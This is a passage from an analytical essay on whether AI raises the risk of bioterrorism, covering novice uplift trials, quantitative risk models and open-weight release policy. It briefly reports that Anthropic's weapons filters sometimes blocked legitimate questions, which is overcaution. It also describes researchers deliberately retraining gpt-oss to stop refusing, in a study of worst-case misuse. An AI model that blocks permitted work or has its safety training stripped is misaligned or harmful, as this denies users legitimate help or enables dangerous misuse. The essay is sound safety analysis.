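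These results rest on a single trial and few forecasters. The groups' forecasts for novices with AI showed the difference with the strongest statistical support, with a median of 40 percent among virologists and 20 percent among everyone else, but even that was not quite significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how stable the ranking was, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in more than three quarters of the samples, which is suggestive but well short of the usual standard of proof.

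The forecasters also had to guess how strict the test would be. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of the original after the trial ended, but before they knew which group had made which sample. The volunteers had received too little material to reach the original mark reliably. A virologist could therefore have judged the novices' ability correctly and still been wrong about how many would pass.

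After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6 and 7.5 percent. Their agreement doesn't show how well anyone can predict such a result, because in a group of 77 whose true chance of success was 7 percent, luck alone could produce a success rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent.

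### From the screen to the bench

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets of test questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet had an accuracy of about 5 percent, while those with AI reached just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

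Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On one virology test, the novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without, while the experts scored 22 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten of the 57 participants, all without a scientific background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Most of the others did one programming task each.

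AI brought no gain on only one set of problems, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58 percent, and the group with it scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search for it, which is where AI might have helped most. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because some models also refused to help with this task and the volunteers' instructions accidentally left out a required part.

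The two studies used many of the same models, so better technology cannot explain why AI helped so much more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, gives this figure in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Novices in the laboratory could ask o3 for help every day for eight weeks, but this increased the number who finished only slightly, if at all.

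Benchmark questions give a model the relevant details in an expert's vocabulary. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Novices fail to use some of a model's knowledge even outside the laboratory. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent by themselves, but the novices who could consult them scored only 25 percent. Many of the novices did not know when to trust the model, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers.

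The models' mistakes are another part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, and DNA assembly was the only one of the five tasks at which the AI group did worse. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the records of the volunteers' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave better advice.

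Better AI advice would probably raise the success rate at DNA assembly, because wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use is a failure of explicit knowledge, and developers have been correcting such failures quickly. A better chatbot would have made little difference if the novices had failed only because they were clumsy. Its effect on the virus task, which more than four fifths of the AI group failed, is harder to predict because that task depends more on careful handling.

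### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). It asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, a routine job that takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. Three of the AI group and one of the internet-only group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, though a chemical test confirmed the protein in only three and two of those cases, respectively.

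Romero-Severson and colleagues call this consistent with uplift, which is true, but ten people provide little evidence of it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a final gap at least this favourable to AI about half the time. Staff also helped volunteers who were stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

The pilot's observations were more useful than its counts of successes and failures, which would not have revealed two problems that a developer could fix. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text model they used later did not have this problem, but some volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

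The Los Alamos team concluded that their task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly complete it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can do. But the Cambridge trial shows that such tasks can require much larger trials. When only one person in fifteen succeeds, a trial needs hundreds of volunteers to detect a doubling of the success rate. A very hard task works well only if AI makes a very large difference, because then even a few successes in the AI group stand out against none in the control group.

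### Biologists with doctorates

Novices may be the wrong people to study, since people with training can better use good advice and reject bad advice. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Six used only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Graders scored the plans out of 96 points and checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

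The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet group. One reader of Anthropic's chart estimated that plans earned an average of 64% of the available points with the model and 37% without it. Another reading puts the score without the model at 27%, perhaps because the chart includes a second control group from an earlier trial. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6.

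No participant in Anthropic's trial wrote a complete plan, and even the best plan had two critical errors, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that a plan was 64 percent likely to work. Both groups would have scored zero if Anthropic had counted only complete successes, as the main measure in the Cambridge trial did. Hong and colleagues would have found an advantage for AI if they had reported only progress through the steps. The trials conflict less than their headline results suggest, because AI can help people get further through a task without increasing the number who complete it.

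The groups were small, and the scores appear noisy. People who used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier round averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by those who used Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three, which may have helped. Mythos Preview working by itself made 4.0 errors, so the biologists' training added little to the written plan, though it might have added much more in laboratory work. Anthropic stresses that even a plan with a perfect score would be difficult for experts to carry out.

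In June 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, two of them among the world's best on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease expert. The teams wrote their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

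Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to tell. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take both of the top places one time in five, and this would still sometimes happen if specialists were somewhat better. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure what AI added. The estimate of the time saved is an expert forecast about work that nobody did, and forecasts of that kind were wrong about the laboratory trial.

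The evidence is also divided on who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 found instead that it helped users more if they already knew more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which is roughly what the generalist biologists did.

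### The people and projects no trial has covered

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of what AI adds to the work of skilled people in a real laboratory, or a repeat of the Cambridge trial with models from 2026. Yet AI may make a dangerous project feasible for skilled people first, because they face fewer other obstacles. They are also harder to study than novices because their abilities vary more, from those of a recent graduate to those of a professor with twenty years of laboratory experience, so a small trial could easily put most of the ablest people in one group. Righetti adds that success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

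The 1.4-times gain in the Cambridge trial was also an average. A few unusually able or determined people could have gained much more, and they matter most if one success is enough for an attack. Hong and colleagues looked for signs that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, including those with better reasoning skills or more experience of AI. They found none, but they could check only the cell-growing task, because too few people had succeeded at the harder ones.

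The trial lasted eight weeks, while real weapons programmes took years. More people in the AI group had reached the later steps when the trial ended. With more time, that group might have completed more tasks than the internet group, or the internet group might have caught up.

The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker in some ways and harder in others. The volunteers did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and a paid student may give up sooner than someone with a cause. It is therefore unclear whether the success rates of 5 to 7 percent overstate or understate how often real attempts would succeed.

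Volunteers may also have used AI badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Righetti thinks that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, so a trial could understate what practised users can do. However, the volunteers who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the others. That comparison could hide a benefit from using AI more, because people who are struggling ask for more help.

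The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Four new leading models came out while the volunteers were still working. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Benchmarks can keep up with new models, but they help judge danger only if someone knows how a higher score translates into laboratory success. In October 2026, a team at the University of Virginia received a grant to study that link, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

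Automation may make the existing trials less relevant, because in all of them people did the laboratory work by hand. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and direct the machines that carry them out. People still built the laboratory, prepared the supplies and fixed some of the failures. Turner notes that its developers did not measure how much such a system would help a novice.

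Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to judge the models released in between. If a trial showed a large gain, companies could tighten safeguards on models already in use. He says the plan works only for releases that can be reversed, which excludes open-weight models.

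## How is a measured gain in skill converted into a risk to society?

A laboratory trial can show how many more novices complete a task when they have AI, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would raise the chance of a catastrophe. That also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether the police would stop them, and whether an attack would work. To estimate such risks, computer security analysts can consult decades of recorded break-ins, but biological attacks are so rare that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls structured expert judgement the critical source of these estimates.

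Analysts usually write the risk as a chain of numbers and ask experts to estimate each one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one panel estimates every number in the chain at several levels of AI capability, so that analysts can look up the risk for a model of any given capability. Each expert also gives a range, which reflects uncertainty about the numbers but not about whether the chain is the right one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls attempts to quantify AI risk "nascent".

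### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through one such chain for GovAI, a research organisation. He considered lone attackers, meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist group directs, who make a known virus and release it. An attack counts if the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model divides potential attackers by education:

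| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a good laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

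For the biologists, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the expected number of attacks is 0.0059 a year. The graduates add 0.0016 and everyone else 0.0005, for a total of about 0.008. Righetti gives each attack a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16 percent. His published figure is 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

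The report's summary labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the numbers are the share who would not be. A table in the body of the report lists almost the same figures as a success rate, and Righetti gives biologists the highest figure because they can offer more believable reasons for their work. The summary's label also doesn't fit the report's estimate that 89,000 people could carry out an attack today. If 65 percent of the biologists and 26 percent of the others were stopped, the number would be about 306,000.

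The figure for graduates is also unclear, since it is 26 percent in the detailed tables, 33 percent in the summary and 50 percent in the text. Righetti started from about 20 percent for novices in general and raised it, because someone able to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. Mueller left out this dependence between steps in his twenty obstacles to nuclear terrorism. But the starting figure is based on a mixture of loosely related cases, including 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which ten succeeded, and 23 elaborate heists, of which only five failed.

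### Why the published figures do not multiply out

Righetti's results come from a simulation that picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The published result is the median of these products. Many of the inputs have a long tail of high values, and medians behave unexpectedly for such quantities.

The report puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35 percent for biologists, 0.1 percent for graduates and 0.05 percent for others. These add up to 0.5 percent, but the combined figure is 1 percent, because the median of a total can exceed the sum of the medians. Suppose three people each independently have a 30 percent chance of receiving a $1,000 bill. The median bill is zero for each person, but the median total is $1,000, because about two times in three at least one of them gets a bill.

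The difference between the median and the average matters more for deaths. An epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people on average, and 0.15 percent of that is 3,750 deaths a year, but the published median is 2,000. The average is well above the median because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. A government weighing harms against benefits should use the average, since it accounts for those rare disasters. If the results follow a lognormal curve, as most of the inputs do, the published range implies an average of roughly 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the published median. Most of that average comes from extreme cases, which are the least understood.

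### From ten extra graduates in a hundred to a sevenfold risk

The main AI scenario starts from an imaginary three-month trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1 to 11 percent. AI also helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Under these conditions, and with no new safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly risk rises from 0.15 to about 1.0 percent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent. The median number of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

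The trial would supply only one of the changes behind this increase. Making the changes one at a time, by simple multiplication, shows how much each contributes:

| Change to the model | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1 to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success doubles to 40%, and other people's rises from 0.1 to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

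The measured gain in skill triples the risk. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's judgement that a model good enough to teach graduates would also help everyone else, and that easier success would attract more people. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the imaginary trial would not test them. Better attack plans don't change the estimate, because Righetti assumes that the people who reach the planning stage with AI would be less able than those who reached it without AI, which would roughly cancel out the benefit of better plans.

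Even the first step may overstate the increase in risk. The model counts anyone who puts in a month of work as having tried, but Righetti estimates that only 32 percent of these people would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. Volunteers in a trial stay for all three months. A ten-point gain among them would therefore be about a three-point gain among everyone who puts in at least a month, unless AI also makes people more persistent or gives much more help to those who continue past three months. With a gain of three points instead of ten, the first step would raise the risk to 0.26 percent.

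The Cambridge trial of 2025 found no sign of a ten-point gain, and only the very top of its confidence interval reaches that far.

### How many people would try

Righetti thinks his best-supported estimates are those of the size of each group and the severity of epidemics. He thinks his weakest are those of how many people would try and whether any known virus would spread if someone released it.

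For the second of these, Righetti puts the chance that a known design could cause an epidemic at about 40 percent. Whether one could is a fact about viruses, so the answer is the same for every attacker. If no known design could cause an epidemic, the risk from this kind of attack is close to zero, and if one could, the risk is two and a half times the model's estimate. Experts and superforecasters split into two camps on this question. Righetti withholds most of his reasoning because it could help an attacker.

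The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate because it depends on motives. One approach is to count past cases. Righetti had a researcher search the record, who found about two people with science degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. Righetti converts this to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Another approach is to compare epidemic terrorism with other rare violence. He guesses that it might be about as common as publicly known plots by Americans to kill their president, or roughly 0.1 per million. In a survey, experts and superforecasters gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million for graduates. Righetti chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

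The public record may also miss most attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, over thirty times as many. Security agencies may know more, and he suggests that they could narrow this estimate further than outside researchers can. An American intelligence official made a similar point about terrorism in 2006 testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, saying that the key questions were "primarily not highly technical in nature" but concerned what actual adversaries wanted and could do.

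Ability and intent are probably also correlated. A person who expects a project to take a year and have a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects it to take three months and have a 20 percent chance. People who work with viruses are also more aware that such weapons are possible. Righetti accounts for this correlation between groups by assuming that biologists are ten times as likely to try as graduates. As a result, biologists account for about three quarters of today's risk in the model, though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people it covers. In the AI scenario, their share of the risk falls to about a fifth.

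Within each group, however, the model treats would-be attackers as no more or less skilled than the rest. The risk depends on the skill of those few people. If would-be attackers among the graduates were three times as likely as their classmates to have the necessary skill, that group's contribution to the risk would triple. They could also be less skilled than their classmates, since research on lone terrorists finds that many are incompetent.

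The public record provides a rough check on the model's figures. If 0.03 per million of all 20 million graduates tried each year, including those with no hope of success, there would be 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years. The public record contains about two. Either most attempts stay secret, people who would fail seldom try, or the figure of 0.03 per million is too high. If people who would fail seldom try, an AI model that made more people able to succeed, or merely made them believe they could, would also increase the number who try.

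In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' success in the laboratory to 10 percent, with nothing else changed, leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the number who would attempt an attack, to one per million, leaves it below 33,000. Doing both raises it above 100,000. A laboratory trial cannot detect this interaction because its volunteers do not intend to attack anyone.

### Asking forecasters for the risk itself

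Researchers can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly, without estimating each link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

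The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 percent. The forecast fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept the most advanced models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safety training, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Nobody has tested how well these measures would work together, so this drop is also a forecast.

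Most of the respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports a follow-up test in which AI already had. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5 percent. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters in the Cambridge trial's companion survey about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was still 0.3 percent. The two panels may have differed, although both were mostly specialists and superforecasters. Another possible explanation is that people who think an achievement is far off imagine it arriving together with many other advances, and so associate it with more risk than they would if it came early and alone.

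The companion survey counted any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the forecasters' first answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The fifteen people who had best predicted the trial's results differed little from the others, with a median of 0.18 percent.

After the forecasters learned that AI had helped novices less than they expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They had also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. This fivefold uplift raised the median only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3 percent.

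These answers are more consistent than they may seem. If novices account for about a third of the risk, and the risk from them grows in proportion to their success rate, then a fivefold increase in their success multiplies the total risk by 2.3 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 4. The forecasts rose by factors of 2.3 and 4.3. The forecasters may therefore have thought that most of the risk comes from trained people, governments and accidents, which better teaching for novices would hardly affect.

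| Forecast | Event | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Eleven reviewers of his model | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

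The similar figures only weakly confirm one another, because they describe different events and different advances in AI. Righetti also used answers from the 2025 survey to set several of his inputs. His reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, which probably moved their estimates closer to his. Even so, some of their ranges did not overlap.

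Forecasters in the companion survey also agreed more closely in the second round. By then they had seen the trial's results and one another's answers, so some may have moved towards the group's view. Discussion does not always bring forecasts closer together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2030. The superforecasters' final median was 0.25 percent and the experts' was 1.22 percent.

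### False precision

Critics object that numbers like these make guesses look like measurements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They are writing about human extinction, but forecasts of engineered epidemics also have no past cases to count. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) had already criticised an official American model for mathematical mistakes and for "fidelity far exceeding existing data".

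Experience is unlikely to show which forecasts are right. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. A decade without an epidemic would therefore only slightly favour the lower figure, and it would take about 250 years without one to favour it by twenty to one.

Righetti replies that decisions about AI will rest on assumptions about these risks anyway, and that a simple model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good defence of the chain of inputs, because two experts who both call an attack "unlikely" may differ by a factor of 200 in the probability they mean, and nobody can tell until they state numbers. Because he published his inputs, a reader can see that a row is mislabelled, or that more than half of the predicted increase comes from assumptions that a laboratory trial would not test.

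It defends the headline result less well, because that result can circulate without its range, as the average from Lugar's survey on nuclear terrorism did. In his abstract, Righetti gives the rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and says that uncertainty is high, but leaves out the ranges. The ranges overlap, since today's risk could be as high as 1.4 percent, above his central estimate for the AI scenario.

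Most of the uncertainty is about inputs that the two estimates share, so their overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference. If only a tenth as many people would try as Righetti assumes, both risks fall by a factor of ten, and the risk with AI is still seven times the risk without it. The model is therefore better at estimating how many times AI would multiply the risk than at estimating the risk itself.

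A decision about a release, however, depends on how many deaths it would add. OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or has an economic cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and Righetti concludes that his AI scenario qualifies. With a tenth as many would-be attackers, which is still within his range, there would be about 1,200 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000, valued at about $10 billion. It would then be unclear whether the scenario counts as severe, even though the trial's result and the sevenfold increase would be the same.

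## How should the release of AI model weights be judged when the barriers cannot be measured?

Estimates of how much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but developers still have to decide what to publish. A company can act on a rough estimate and correct it later if it offers the model as an online service, but not if it publishes the model's weights.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explains why developers lose control of model weights once they release them. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The developer of an open-weight model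 cannot see who uses it or for what, and cannot cut anyone off. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

A developer that withholds a harmless model loses some benefits but can still publish it next year, whereas publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show how much, because delaying many useful models for years would also be a serious loss.

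### The case for openness

Many people who favour open weights see the developer's loss of control as an advantage. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its own work and need not worry that the developer will withdraw or change it. NTIA adds that open weights let small firms and universities take part in AI research, which reduces the market power of a few large developers.

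Defenders also argue that openness makes AI safer, because academics and non-profit groups with no advanced model of their own can study how an open one works and look for flaws in it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released that November with the American company's first open-weight model, makes this argument and adds that open weights spread the benefits of AI among many people. In computer security, a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who must fix it. Some commenters to the NTIA also argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech.

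Like the risks, these benefits are hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. It cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national income in the long run, but model weights may not have a similar effect.

Spending is also a poor guide to a model's value. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of a Chinese open-weight model for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid the developer nothing, although the model is evidently useful.

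### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The history of nuclear weapons may seem to show that publishing dangerous knowledge is fairly safe. Nobody could recall the Smyth Report after its release in 1945, just as nobody can recall released model weights, yet only ten states have built nuclear weapons.

Much of that safety came from the scarcity of fissile material, which a downloaded model does not supply. In Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, even if terrorists who had the material were certain to succeed in making a bomb, the yearly risk would be only about 2.5 times as high. AI might also help someone plan a theft, but better technical advice alone would not remove the main obstacle, which is obtaining the material. Such advice would be more useful to a state that can make its own.

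The same model could matter more in biology, where no ingredient is as scarce as enriched uranium. It could matter most in attacks on computers, which require little except skill and computing power. In work for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the model could, without human help, build complete programs for breaking into computer systems. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but US government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at such work.

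The comparison also fails because governments could correct their mistakes about nuclear weapons. For example, they tightened controls after discovering Khan's network, and inspectors could verify that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. Bad forecasts did less damage because governments usually had time to respond.

Nobody can count or collect the copies of a file. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, compares Chinese AI models with the Chinese telecommunications equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. That equipment was in known places, but a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, whose users may never learn where the model came from.

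### Who has to prove what

When nobody can measure the added risk well, the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. One rule is to release a model unless someone shows that it adds risk, and the opposite rule is to withhold it unless someone shows that it is safe. The two rules would usually give the same answer if the evidence were good. When the evidence is poor, nobody can prove either danger or safety, so the first rule allows the release of almost every model and the second prevents it.

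NTIA's report applied the first rule to government policy. President Biden had asked for it in an executive order of October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to build up the ability to act and to monitor the risks, partly by tracking the capabilities of the leading closed models, which open models would probably match within months or years.

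The agency considered only marginal risk, which meant that an open model had to add risk compared with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with open models already in circulation. It acknowledged that waiting for evidence of added risk posed a serious problem, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might come only after its release.

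American policy has since moved towards promoting open models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Özcan and colleagues noted growing support in the White House that year for American leadership in open-weight AI. In November 2026, the chairs of the two House committees urged the United States to build up its own supply of open-weight models. They object to the Chinese models mainly because they come from China. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, advises developers of open and closed general-purpose models to take safety measures before release.

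Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was closer to the second rule. Its policy required stronger protections for a model unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below a certain level of danger. Anthropic had not determined this for its new model, Claude Opus 4, and could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. The company therefore added systems that check whether requests or answers involve help with such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these systems and the measures meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

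The decision was cautious, but Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4. The protections needed some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, and Anthropic said it might relax them if further tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared. A developer of open weights cannot rely on such protections, because users can remove them. If that developer had the same doubt about a model, being equally cautious would mean not publishing it.

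Proof of safety is also hard to define. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, the second rule would forbid every open release, including harmless ones.

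Krueger's point goes too far for weak models, because a model that fails at the easy parts of a task is unlikely to help much with the whole task. The point becomes more important as models improve, because a model that passes every knowledge test might or might not help someone in a laboratory. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that its models had reached the next level of danger.

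### Two releases

OpenAI used parts of both rules before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that OpenAI asked. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

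In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) addressed these questions by acting as an attacker with AI expertise and more than a million dollars to spend on computing. They retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and at breaking into computers. Even then, it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level, on most tests. In the most realistic computer attacks, neither model succeeded without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the weights.

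Earlier open releases had usually come with figures on how often the model refused dangerous requests, which are a poor guide to what an altered copy would do. Wallace and colleagues clearly improved on this by testing a deliberately altered copy of gpt-oss. They did not retrain the other open models they compared it with, so they probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. But they worked for the company that wanted to publish the model, some of their tests were too imprecise to separate models of similar ability, and they ran no laboratory trial.

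Reflection AI relied more on comparison when it published its Beam model in November 2026. Its rule was that a release should not add to existing risk. It rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber attacks and for loss of human control. The company defines that rating partly by comparison with similar open-weight models, so if all open models became more dangerous together, each could still qualify as "Limited".

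Whether Beam's biology scores are concerning depends on what they are compared with. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, while the median expert, answering questions in their own field, scored below 31 percent. That gap is a reason for concern. Beam's score was also the highest of 13 open models, but it is unremarkable among them because the top five were within about a point of each other. Neither comparison shows how much Beam would add in a laboratory.

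Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points.

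Reflection AI concluded from this that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group working without AI. It was also too small. If one of ten participants scores above zero, the true share of novices who would do so could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. The company lists the small sample and the lack of laboratory work among the trial's limits, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

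The company also gave weight to how often Beam refused dangerous requests, although users can alter an open model, and to the "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model". Those barriers may well be strong, but nobody has measured how much protection they provide, so the official rating rests partly on an assumption about their strength.

### How small additions build up

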